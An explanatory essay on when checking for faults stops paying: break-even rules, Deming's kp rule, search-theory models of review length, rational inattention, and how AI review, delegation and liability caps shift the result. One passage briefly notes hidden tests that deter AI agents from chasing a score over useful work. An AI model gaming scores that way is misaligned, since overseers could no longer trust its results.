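# When an agent rationally stops checking, and how to keep checks for rare errors in place

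## What a check is worth and when it stops paying

A check is an act that takes time, money or other resources and can reveal a fault before the fault does harm. Examples include a bookkeeper adding up a column twice, a factory testing the parts it buys, and an AI coding agent running tests before it changes a live system. Writers on AI often call this "verification". A check uses resources every time but helps only when there is a fault, so its average benefit shrinks as faults become rarer, and at some point an agent (a person, an organisation or an AI system) does better by not checking. In the twentieth century, quality engineers worked out where that point lies for factory inspection. Economists and AI researchers have since studied harder cases, in which the agent that skips the check does not bear the harm from the fault, or has misjudged from its own record how rare faults are.

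### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, ship a part or merge a change into a program. It can act at once or check first. The choice turns on five quantities:

- p, the base rate: the share of cases that contain a fault.
- c, the cost of one check, including delay and false alarms.
- d, the chance that the check finds a fault that is present.
- L, the loss from an escaped fault, meaning a fault that was present and that nobody caught.
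- s, the cost of stopping or repairing once the check has found the fault.

L is often the sum of several smaller costs. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, gives the example of a freight driver who signs for ten cartons and leaves with nine. The company spends about $25 searching the platform or the truck, $15 sending a driver back and $10 holding the other nine cartons. If the tenth never turns up, the customer can claim its value, which may be $10 or more than $1,000. The driver could avoid all these costs by taking a minute to count the cartons before signing.

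Acting at once costs pL on average. Checking first costs c in every case. In the cases with a fault, the agent then pays s if the check finds it and L if the check misses it:

cost without a check = pL

cost with a check = c + p[ds + (1 − d)L]

Subtract the second line from the first and what remains is pd(L − s) − c. So a check pays when

p · d · (L − s) > c

and the break-even rate, the base rate below which a check costs more than it saves, is

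p* = c / (d(L − s)).

If a check costs 1 and finds 80% of faults, an escaped fault costs 260, and a repair costs 10, then d(L − s) is 0.8 × (260 − 10) = 200. The break-even fault probability p* is therefore 1/200, or 0.5%.

| Base rate | Average cost, no check | Average cost, with check | Loss the check averts, for a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.20 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.5% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
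| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.20 |

At a fault rate of 2%, the check saves 4 for every 1 it costs. At 0.1% it saves only 0.2, and skipping it is right for everyone if the numbers are accurate. A thousand cases then contain one fault on average, so the agent would spend 1,000 on checks to avert a loss of 200. People downstream are also better off, because 0.1% of cases reach them with a fault, compared with 0.4% when the fault rate was 2% and the check was in place. The rule assumes that only average cost matters. An agent that a single escaped fault would ruin should set L well above the repair bill.

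The value of d depends on what counts as finding a fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that review code, reports that its best model, Claude Opus 5, raised a finding on the faulty file in 91.9% of cases and diagnosed the fault correctly in 75%. Both figures are averages over many kinds of fault. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated that the code did something it did not do.

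The gap between those two figures hardly changes p* for a single check, but it matters much more when another check follows. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human code review no longer repays its cost, because developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it while the faults that AI review misses and a person would catch are becoming rarer. This is the break-even argument, with p now standing for the share of changes that are still faulty after AI review. But a shrinking benefit may still exceed the cost, so the paper's conclusion needs numbers to support it. Suppose 2% of changes start out faulty and human review has the costs and detection rate of the example above. If a finding on the right file is enough to get the fault fixed, about 0.16% of changes stay faulty, and human review returns a third of what it costs. If only a correct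 diagnosis is enough, 0.5% stay faulty and human review exactly breaks even, so any rise in L would be a reason to keep it.

### Deming's all-or-nothing rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a version of this rule, known as the kp rule, for parts that arrive from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it, drawing on Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the fraction of incoming parts that are bad, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that contains a bad one. The rule is to inspect no parts if p is below k₁/k₂ and every part if p is above it.

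The kp rule is the break-even rule with d = 1, since Deming assumes that inspection finds every bad part. The inspection cost k₁ is c, and k₂ is L − s; the price of a replacement part drops out because the factory pays it either way. Nothing between zero and 100% comes out cheapest, because every part is the same gamble and if one is worth inspecting they all are. (A check whose length the agent can adjust behaves differently.)

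Inspection wastes money in one of Deming's two examples and saves it in the other. A television maker tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each, when a bad one cost $30 to fix later. The break-even defect rate was 1% and the actual rate was 0.015%, so testing wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake downstream cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to inspect every transaction. One mistake in a thousand is rare by most standards, but whether it justifies inspection depends on c and L.

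The kp rule also needs a process in statistical control, meaning that the fault rate varies only by chance around a steady average. SPC for Excel therefore warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the supplier's process is steady. In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, compared the rule with several manufacturing cases. Full inspection had saved money where the rule required it, but in several of them the process never improved enough for the factory to stop inspecting everything.

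The inputs to the kp rule are also hard to estimate. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, notes that a factory must do a lot of inspection before it knows p. He adds that two analysts can reach quite different values of k₁ and k₂ from the same departments' figures. An analyst in doubt tends to set k₂ too high, and full inspection becomes the habit. Applied carelessly, the rule can therefore produce too much checking as easily as too little.

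A single average can also hide differences between kinds of case. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), which studies having one AI model review another's work, points out that a policy of reviewing every completed turn spends reviews on status updates and refusals too. The opposite mistake is to skip every check because the average risk is low. Suppose 1,000 cases contain one fault on average, as in the last row of the table, but 40 recognisable cases carry a 2% risk each. Checking only those 40 costs 40 and averts an expected loss of 160. The rule therefore applies separately to each kind of case that the agent can tell apart beforehand.

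### Four ways a locally rational skip can be wrong

Skipping a check is locally rational when it is the agent's best choice in the present case, given its own beliefs and what it stands to gain or lose, regardless of the effect on others or on later cases. It can still be the wrong choice, for one of four reasons.

The agent may bear only part of the loss. If a tenth of L − s in the example falls on the agent and the rest on other people, the agent's own break-even rate is 1/(0.8 × 25), or 5%. At base rates between 0.5% and 5%, the agent does best for itself by skipping a check that would benefit the group as a whole. At 2%, skipping the check saves the agent 0.6 per case but leaves the whole group 3 worse off. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory of AI around a similar gap between private and collective interests. In their model, computing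 power keeps reducing the cost of work, while limits on human time keep verification expensive. Firms come to find it privately rational to deploy unverified AI systems because they take the gains while much of the risk falls on others.

The agent's estimate of p may be wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check short briefs that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A firm can mislead itself in much the same way. Deming knew of a company that appeared to reduce its defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors, until the defective goods came back with claims.

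Even an honest estimate depends on what the reviewers count as a fault. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors made by three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations), found that changing only the review standard raised the share of flagged notes from 28% to 97%. Counting trivial slips raises p and lowers the average L, so an agent that takes p from one standard and L from another will get a meaningless p*.

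Confirming that an error rate is low also takes many audits. By Lijo's calculation, an agent needs about 3/p* audited cases, all of them clean, before it can be 95% confident that the base rate is below break-even. In the worked example, that is roughly 600 cases. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a steeper increase for a related task, testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. There, when errors become ten times rarer, the test can need a hundred times as many samples. When the estimate of the base rate is uncertain, a mistaken skip can lose much more than a needless check. A needless check loses at most c, which is 1 in the example, while a mistaken skip at a base rate of 2% loses 3 on average, and more as p or L rises.

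The base rate may change later. If a supplier switches to a cheaper material, or a software company updates the model behind a tool, a fault rate of 0.1% could become 2%. Skipping the check was correct when the agent chose it, but would now lose 3 a case. An agent that has stopped checking has no routine way to notice the change, because it finds no faults whatever the true rate is.

Finally, a check may have benefits that the formula leaves out. It may inform other people, as when a failed inspection shows the purchasing department which supplier to drop, and it may deter careless or dishonest work. Puntel thinks the indirect effects of inspecting samples of a supplier's goods are likely to matter much more than the direct ones, because a supplier whose goods keep failing either improves its methods or loses the customer. In such cases p depends partly on the checking. Suppose regular checks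 hold p at 0.1% and without them it would drift up to 2%. At 0.1%, the table gives 0.26 a case for skipping and 1.06 for checking, but if the agent skips for that reason, p will rise and skipping will soon come to 5.20 a case, as in the top row.

### Three reasons for a missing check

An observer who sees an agent act without checking cannot tell why. The check may not be worth doing, the agent may mistakenly believe that it isn't, or the agent may have forgotten to check.

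Lijo runs into this difficulty with an experiment on management consultants. Those who had an AI model for a task it handled badly worked faster than the control group and were wrong more often. The published results could mean that the consultants trusted the model too much, or that they knew its error rate and had little at stake in the answer. Lijo suggests two experiments that could distinguish these explanations, one in which the stakes vary and one in which people are told the true error rate.

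The same interventions can serve as a rough test of why an agent stopped checking in other cases. An agent with a mistaken belief starts checking when it is told the right value of p and accepts it. Lijo's AI reviewer did this, skipping figures when it had a false error rate and checking them when it had the true one. An agent that forgot needs only a reminder. If the check isn't worthwhile for the agent, neither the facts nor a reminder will give it a reason to change. If the check isn't worthwhile for anyone else either, the agent should be left alone. If other people bear most of the loss, somebody has to make the check less of a burden for the agent, make the agent answer for more of L, or take the choice away from it.

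## How much to check as errors become rarer

An agent can often choose how long to check as well as whether to check at all. An editor, for example, can skim a report or trace every figure to its source. An agent with that choice does best to shorten its checks gradually as faults become rarer, and the shorter checks can miss enough of the remaining faults to cancel out the gain in quality.

### Choosing how long to look

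Lijo models this choice with search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy to plan searches for targets at sea. Koopman (1957) described how best to divide a limited search effort. Lijo treats a fault in an AI system's draft as the target and the reviewer's time as the effort.

Suppose that a checker takes κ minutes on average to find a fault that is present, and that the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

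d(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, five minutes of checking find 63% of faults, ten minutes find 86% and fifteen find 95%. Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one fault that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the checker settles on V beforehand and reads for the whole time. With L and s now in minutes of work, the average cost of a case is

V + p[d(V)s + (1 − d(V))L].

A little more checking costs 1 per minute. It averts loss at a rate of p · e^(−V/κ) · (L − s)/κ per minute, which is the chance that a fault is present and still hidden, times the rate of finding it, times the saving from finding it. The checker should stop when this rate has fallen to 1. Solving for V gives the best checking time,

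V* = κ ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(L − s).

If p is below p†, even the first moment of looking isn't worth it, so V* is zero. This makes p† the break-even rate for a check that the agent can make as short as it likes.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped fault costs 600, so p† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Base rate | Minutes of checking | Share of faults found | Cases with an escaped fault | Average total cost in minutes |
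|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6 |

In the fourth column, the share of cases with an escaped fault stays the same as the base rate falls from 30% to 1%. The checker keeps looking until the chance of a remaining fault falls to p†, which takes longer with a worse draft. The escape rate is p · e^(−V*/κ), which equals p† for any p above p†. A better producer therefore saves the checker time and lowers the total cost, but users receive as many faults as before. They receive fewer only once p drops below p† and the checker has stopped checking.

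With a check of fixed length, escapes jump when the agent stops checking. The check in the earlier worked example found 80% of faults and stopped being worthwhile at a base rate of 0.5%. As the base rate falls to that point, escapes fall to 0.1%, then jump to 0.5% when the agent drops the check. An adjustable check produces no jump because it shrinks to nothing as p approaches p†.

Because V* depends on the logarithm of the base rate p, each tenfold fall in p saves the same amount of checking time, 2.3κ minutes (11.5 in the example), as long as p stays above p†. If the stakes are high enough to put p† below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves as much checking time as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

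A constant escape rate can still mean more harm if the volume of work grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half. If the reviewers instead used the better screening to save time, as the search model predicts, the error rate would stay the same and harmful approvals would triple.

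While checking continues, the escape rate falls only if p† falls. One way to lower p† is to make faults easier to find, such as by attaching sources to a report or tests to a program. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate halves to 0.42%. The check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 at a base rate of 10%, but at 1% it lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 because looking is now worth more. Raising L has a similar effect on escapes but always lengthens the check.

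### The cost of trusting too much or too little

All this assumes a calibrated checker, one whose belief about p is correct. Suppose instead that the checker believes the base rate is p/m, so that m = 10 means trusting the producer ten times too much. Putting p/m into the formula for V* shortens the check by κ ln m minutes and multiplies escapes by m, from p† to mp†. Each extra escape costs L − s more than a repair would have, so the added loss is (m − 1)p†(L − s), which is (m − 1)κ. Subtracting the time saved leaves a net loss of

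κ(m − 1 − ln m).

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the checker saves about 12 minutes a case, including time not spent on repairs, so timing only the checker would show an improvement. But everyone together loses 33.5 minutes a case, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%.

The same formula applies to too little trust, where m is below 1. A checker who thinks faults are ten times as common as they are spends 11.5 minutes too long on each case and saves 4.5 minutes because fewer faults escape, for a net loss of 7 minutes. In units of κ, the loss is 6.7 for tenfold over-trust and 1.4 for tenfold under-trust. Lijo concludes that a checker who has to be wrong should err "in the paranoid direction".

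That advice weakens as faults become rarer. The figure of 6.7κ holds only while p is above 10p†, or 8.5% in the example. Below that, the over-trusting checker has already stopped checking and cannot check less. At a base rate of 3%, tenfold over-trust loses 6.4 minutes a case, slightly less than the 7 lost to tenfold under-trust. At 0.5%, over-trust loses nothing, because a calibrated checker would not check either, while under-trust still wastes 6.4 minutes. Tenfold under-trust therefore loses less time than tenfold over-trust only when p is more than about 3.7 times p†.

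The formula also applies to a checker who has the right beliefs but bears only a tenth of L − s. That checker's own break-even rate is ten times p†, so their best checking time is the same as tenfold over-trust would produce. The recorded minutes and escapes would be the same in both cases, as would the loss to the whole group.

### Where the constant escape rate breaks down

The constant escape rate depends on the exponential curve. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to Koopman's work, derives that curve by treating a searcher's path as many short pieces scattered at random over an area. Each piece has a small, independent chance of passing close enough to the target, and multiplying the chances of missing gives an exponential. Some spots are searched twice and others not at all, so enough effort to sweep the whole area once finds the target only 63% of the time.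 With the same effort, a perfect sensor moving in parallel lanes always finds it, and its chance of success rises in proportion to effort up to that point. A common model of visual search from aircraft gives 79%. Koopman thought real searches fall between the random and perfect cases.

A checklist can come close to the perfect sensor. If the checker looks at each item once and always catches any fault in it, each minute of checking is as valuable as the last until the list is finished. Deming's all-or-nothing rule then applies again, and no faults escape as long as the checker keeps checking. When the producer improves enough for the checker to stop, the rate of escaped faults rises from zero to the full base rate. Lijo's AI reviewer mostly looked up either all nine figures in a brief or none.

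Search theorists knew early on that the exponential curve did not suit every problem. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, wrote that it had "definite drawbacks" in some applications and extended Koopman's solution to other curves. For a single case, if the checker stops partway through, the escape rate at the best stopping time is

1 / (h(L − s)),

where h is the chance per minute, at the moment of stopping, of finding a fault that is still there. In the search model h is always 1/κ, which is why the escape rate never moves. In practice h may well change during a check.

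h will fall if the easy faults turn up first. In that case, a checker who starts from a lower base rate stops earlier, while faults are still fairly easy to find, and fewer escape. For example, a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the exponential, has an h that falls over time when its shape is set to 0.5. With this curve and the same costs and time scale as before, escapes drop from 2.4% to 1.4% as the base rate goes from 10% to 3%, so a better producer does improve quality in this case.

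But h may rise if, for example, a reviewer has to understand a program before noticing anything wrong with it. A brief look is then almost useless, and the checker does best to check properly or not at all. With a Weibull shape of 2, the best checking time drops from 5.6 minutes to zero when the base rate falls below 1.33%. Escapes then jump from 0.38% to 1.33%, so a slightly better producer makes the delivered work more than three times as faulty. Lijo tried both shapes and found that the escape rate drifts, but over-trust was still not worthwhile. In 11 of 12 comparisons it made checkers faster but let more faults through, and in the other it made no difference.

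The result also changes a little if the checker stops at the first fault instead of reading to the end. If it has found no fault, it stops once the chance that the draft hides one has fallen to p†. The constant is now the share of faulty drafts among those that pass without a repair. A better producer has more drafts that pass this way, so escapes rise slightly as the base rate falls, from 0.60% at a base rate of 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

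A constant rate of escapes also doesn't guarantee constant harm. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how AI can speed up single tasks yet slow down a whole workflow, notes that its basic model lets review change how often errors escape but not how serious they are. The search model simplifies in the same way, using a single L. If a short look catches the glaring errors but subtle ones take longer to find, the errors that escape when the base rate is 1% may be quite different from those that escape when it is 30%.

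Lijo lists the constant escape rate as a prediction still to be tested. The safer conclusion is that an agent free to shorten its checks will lose some of the gain from a better producer. How much it loses depends on how h changes during the check.

### When the worker can also do the task by hand

The search model starts with a finished draft. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts one step earlier, with a worker who can do the task manually, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs success against effort. An institution judges the worker, giving more weight to success and less to the worker's effort than the worker does.

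The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed to the AI, so the best share is almost always all or nothing. Small changes in the worker's skill or in the AI can therefore cause sudden switches between the three ways of working. Penalizing heavy reliance on the AI makes these switches more gradual, but some workers still hand over work when the institution would be better off if they did not.

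In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI alone 65%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution, which also bears 0.3 of the cost of the worker's effort. One worker is poor at spotting AI errors and has an effort cost of 1 for doing the task by hand. Handing the task to the AI would save that 1 but lose 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 on average, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the average loss shrinks to 0.7 and the worker hands everything over unchecked. Success then falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution is worse off by 26 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 1. It stays worse off than when the worker did the task by hand until the AI's success rate reaches about 74%.

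This happens even when the worker has no mistaken beliefs. A worker who wrongly thought that the 65% AI had already reached 70% would hand the task over at once, and success would fall to 65%. Better checking can also lower success. A worker for whom the task costs 1.25 switches from manual work to checked AI work once the checking is good enough to make this worthwhile for them. At that point the checking catches only about a fifth of the AI's errors, so success drops from 75% to 71%.

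Huang and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result than Lijo because they compare the AI's work with the human work it replaces. In their model, a better AI can lower the success rate by attracting workers who were doing the task more accurately themselves, whereas a better draft in Lijo's basic model leaves escapes unchanged or reduces them.

The evidence for their model is thin. They fit it to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, and they present this as an illustration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it. The clinician got every label right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician took longer with the AI, and the estimated time saving appears only after they subtract an allowance for using the interface.

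### When faults become harder to find

So far κ has stayed the same while the producer improved, but it might rise. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and argues that highly accurate output can therefore take more effort to verify. If the base rate falls from 10% to 3% and κ doubles to 10 minutes, p† also doubles, and escapes rise from 0.85% to 1.7% even though the producer makes fewer faults.

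Catalini and colleagues give a different reason, the loss of expertise. In their theory, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time until the truth about a result is known, which may be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Experts can judge the result sooner, but they also charge more, so verification becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. A firm verifies a task only if the cost of verification is below its budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. This cost does not depend on the base rate of faults. If the firm sets its budget at the loss that verification would avert, the budget shrinks as faults become rarer, and the firm's rule for when to verify becomes the break-even rule.

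In this theory, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulated tasks, and lose it when they do neither. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually halves and, if wages stay the same, the cost of verification doubles. By taking over that work, a better AI makes its remaining errors harder to catch. How quickly this happens depends on how fast expertise fades and how well simulated practice replaces real work. Catalini and colleagues assume values for both instead of measuring them.

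They also expect competitive markets to provide too little verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reaches a more qualified result. In its model, checks such as hidden tests also discourage AI agents from chasing a score instead of doing useful work. If the amount of AI is fixed and firms share no risk, owners buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would benefit society. If firms share a risk, verification also makes losses less likely, and moving a little spending from extra AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Whether firms check too little therefore depends on how much one firm's failures endanger the others and on what the firm would otherwise buy with the money.

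## Rational inattention: when an agent stops looking altogether

In the search model, a minute of checking counts as the same effort whatever the checker expects to find. In rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, the effort depends on how much the agent learns, and an agent that is already 99.9% sure a case is sound has little left to learn. The difference matters a great deal for rare faults. If each test takes a fixed effort, doubling the loss from an escaped fault roughly halves the base rate at which an agent stops checking, but if the effort depends on the information gained, the same doubling can cut that rate more than fiftyfold.

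### How much information a check provides

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory of agents who could find out almost anything but have to spend effort to take it in. An agent begins with a prior, its belief before looking. Here a case either has a fault or doesn't, so the prior is p, the base rate of faults as the agent sees it. The agent then chooses a signal, which is anything that tends to come out differently for faulty and sound cases, such as the impression a reviewer gets from skimming a report. The signal moves the agent's belief up or down, and the agent acts on this updated belief, called the posterior.

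More revealing signals lead to better decisions and cost more. To price them, Sims used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. An outcome with probability q has a surprise of ln(1/q), which is zero if the outcome was certain and large if it was unlikely. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(p) = p · ln(1/p) + (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − p)).

H is highest at a base rate of 50%, where it equals 0.69. This amount, called one bit, is what an agent learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. H falls to 0.33 at a base rate of 10%, 0.098 at 2%, and 0.008 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a fault would be very surprising, but faults are so rare that the average surprise is tiny.

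The mutual information between a signal and the state is the expected drop in entropy from seeing the signal. It is zero for a useless signal and H(p) for one that reveals the state. The model subtracts λ times the mutual information from the agent's payoff, where λ is the attention cost per unit of information. If λ is 5, the deduction for certainty is 3.47 at a base rate of 50%, 0.49 at 2% and 0.04 at 0.1%.

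Measuring attention by mutual information makes sense when questions can take any form. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that mutual information is proportional to the average number of symbols an agent must receive if the message is coded as efficiently as possible. A thousand cases with a 0.1% base rate of faults contain about 11.4 bits of uncertainty. If a well-informed assistant could answer any yes-or-no question about the whole batch, such as whether the first 500 cases are all sound, about a dozen questions would on average find every fault.

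### When stopping drops out of consideration

Suppose an agent can proceed with a case or stop it. If it proceeds, it loses L if the case is faulty and nothing if it is sound. If it stops, it loses s either way. Let L = 20, s = 1 and λ = 5.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what the best strategy looks like in problems of this kind. The agent's choices are partly random, and the chance of taking action a in a given state is

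P(a | state) = P(a) · e^(u(a, state)/λ) / Σ P(b) · e^(u(b, state)/λ).

Here u is the payoff, P(a) is how often the agent takes action a over all cases, and the sum runs over every available action b. An action is more likely if its payoff in that state is high, and if the agent takes it often in general. When 2% of cases are faulty, the agent in the example does best by stopping 81% of the faulty cases and 7.3% of the sound ones, which is 8.8% of all cases.

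If P(stop) is zero, the rule makes the chance of stopping zero in every state, however large L is. An agent that will proceed whatever it learns has no use for a signal, so it doesn't look. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give the exact conditions under which an option drops out in this way. For an agent that always proceeds, the test is to take the advantage of stopping in each state, divide it by λ, exponentiate, and average the results using the prior. Stopping stays out of consideration if the average is at most 1. It is worse than proceeding by s when the case is sound and better by L − s when there is a fault, so the condition is

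(1 − p) · e^(−s/λ) + p · e^((L − s)/λ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying through by e^(s/λ) and solving for p gives the no-attention threshold:

p₀ = (e^(s/λ) − 1) / (e^(L/λ) − 1).

In the example this is 0.221/53.6, or about 0.41%. If faults are rarer than that, the agent lets every case through unseen.

As λ falls towards zero, so does p₀, because an agent that can learn with almost no effort will look for even very rare faults. As λ grows, p₀ approaches s/L, which is 5% here. This is the base rate at which an agent that cannot look would switch from always proceeding to always stopping.

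There is also an upper threshold, a base rate of 18.5%, above which the agent stops every case without looking. In a numerical example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer behaves similarly, deciding without studying the application once an applicant seems about 90% likely to be good, and so hired, or about 90% likely to be bad, and so rejected.

Between the two thresholds, the agent in the fault example checks as follows:

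| Base rate | Faulty cases stopped | Sound cases stopped | Escaped faults, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 48% | 0.19% |
| 2% | 81% | 7.3% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.7% | 0.40% |
| 0.41% | 0% | 0% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

In each of the first four rows, 0.41% of the cases that go ahead are faulty. Maćkowiak and colleagues call this property posterior invariance: small changes in the prior often leave the agent's possible posteriors unchanged and affect only how often it reaches each one. This closely resembles the constant escape rate in the search model, although the two models penalize checking quite differently. Escapes even rise as a share of all cases as the producer's error rate falls from 10% to 0.41%, because the agent stops fewer cases.

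### Why the form of the cost matters

Now suppose that the agent can only buy a perfect test at a set price of 0.5. By the break-even rule, the test is worth buying if p is above 0.5/(L − s), which is 2.6% in the example. The two kinds of cost react very differently to higher stakes:

| Loss from an escaped fault (L) | Agent stops looking below: test at a set price | Agent stops looking below: entropy cost |
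|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 0.41% |
| 40 | 1.3% | 0.0074% |
| 80 | 0.63% | 0.0000025% |

Doubling L from 20 to 40 roughly halves the threshold for the test and divides the entropy threshold by 56.

To see why, suppose that faults become half as common. The average saving from a check then halves under either kind of cost. The test still costs 0.5, so L − s has to double to make the test worth running again. But the entropy cost also nearly halves, because H(p) is close to p · (1 + ln(1/p)) for small p. L only has to rise by about λ to make up for faults becoming 2.7 times rarer (a factor of e). Raising L from 20 to 40 adds four times λ, which makes up for faults becoming about 55 times rarer (a factor of e⁴).

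For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the agent with an entropy cost starts looking once L reaches about 39, while the test at a set price isn't worthwhile until L passes 5,000. Much lower stakes can therefore keep a check for rare faults going when the cost depends on the information gained than when each test has a set price. But the agent with the entropy cost may still not look very hard. If L is 40, it catches only about a quarter of these faults.

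### Preparing for rare events

An agent faces a similar trade-off when it has to divide its attention between common problems and rare ones. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model agents who plan today for two situations that may arise tomorrow, normal times and a rare event. The agents are unsure of the best action in each situation and have a limited number of bits of information to divide between the two. Tomorrow, they must act on the plan they have. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the planned action and the best one, and each bit used on a situation cuts the expected loss there to a quarter of what it was.

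The agents do best to divide their bits so that

probability of the rare event × expected loss in it = probability of normal times × expected loss in them.

An agent that divides its attention optimally makes the probability of an event times the expected loss from a poor plan equal for normal times and the rare event. If one product were larger, moving a little attention to that case would lower the total expected loss. So if the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the expected loss when it happens is a thousand times larger than in normal times. Good decisions in normal times are no evidence that an agent will cope with a rare event.

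Higher stakes in the rare event do not change this ratio. Suppose the agents have ten bits of attention and mistakes are equally harmful in both situations. They use about 7.5 bits on normal times and 2.5 on the rare event. If mistakes in the rare event become a thousand times as harmful, they use five bits on each, but the expected loss in the rare event is still a thousand times larger than in normal times. If mistakes are equally harmful and the agents have fewer than five bits, they don't plan for the rare event at all.

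Planning for normal times can help with a rare event if similar actions work in both, but it helps little unless the similarity is strong. If the best action in normal times and the best action in the rare event have a correlation of 0.5, knowing the first perfectly removes only a quarter of the uncertainty about the second.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that neglecting rare events is socially efficient if agents bear all of their losses and nobody's payoff depends on what others do. A planner would have people with the same limits on attention divide it in the same way, even with the thousandfold loss.

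Limited liability, a cap on how much an agent can lose, changes that conclusion. Agents plan less for the rare event, so when it happens they make larger mistakes and hit the cap more often than in normal times. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to plan for the rare event more than the incentive to plan for normal times, even if the cap is the same in both. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove this for caps that are not too generous. Because society bears the loss above the cap, the planner now wants agents to think more about the rare event than they do.

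A cap has a similar effect in the fault example. Suppose an escaped fault costs everyone together 20 but the agent at most 10. From the table above, the agent's threshold for a test at a set price about doubles, from 2.6% to 5.6%. With an entropy cost, it rises more than eightfold, from 0.41% to 3.5%. At a base rate of 2%, the cap therefore makes an agent with an entropy cost stop looking, and the average cost to everyone rises from 0.32 a case to 0.40. High stakes can keep a check with an entropy cost going only if the agent itself faces them.

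Agents also prepare less for rare events when each wants to act as the others do, because working out the best response to an event is less useful when nobody else has thought about it. Whether this is inefficient depends on two opposing side effects. When agents think harder about a situation, their average action follows events more closely, which can benefit everyone directly but also gives each agent more to work out about what the others will do.

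The main illustration is the Fukushima nuclear accident. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Staff decided to vent one of the reactors to relieve pressure, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, so they improvised through the night. Early the next afternoon the pressure seemed to be falling, but soon after, a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building. The danger was conceivable beforehand, since an earthquake in the year 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and someone had brought this up at a 2009 meeting attended by officials of the plant's owner.

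Maćkowiak and Wiederholt interpret the empty manual as a case where an agent gives the rare event no attention because its probability is low and the company's liability is limited. They call such agents "consciously unprepared" in the published version of their model, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018). The accident fits that description but does not test the model, because carelessness or a belief that the probability was zero would have left the same gap in the manual.

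### Do real checks have an entropy cost?

Many checks don't take less work when faults become rarer. The television maker in Deming's example needed a thousand tests for a thousand circuits, even though the whole batch contained very little uncertainty, because no single test could cover 500 circuits at once. Maćkowiak and colleagues concede this point and repeat Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. A fixed cost per observation better describes that case, as well as a laboratory assay or a fixed suite of software tests. For these checks, the middle column of the stakes table is the better guide.

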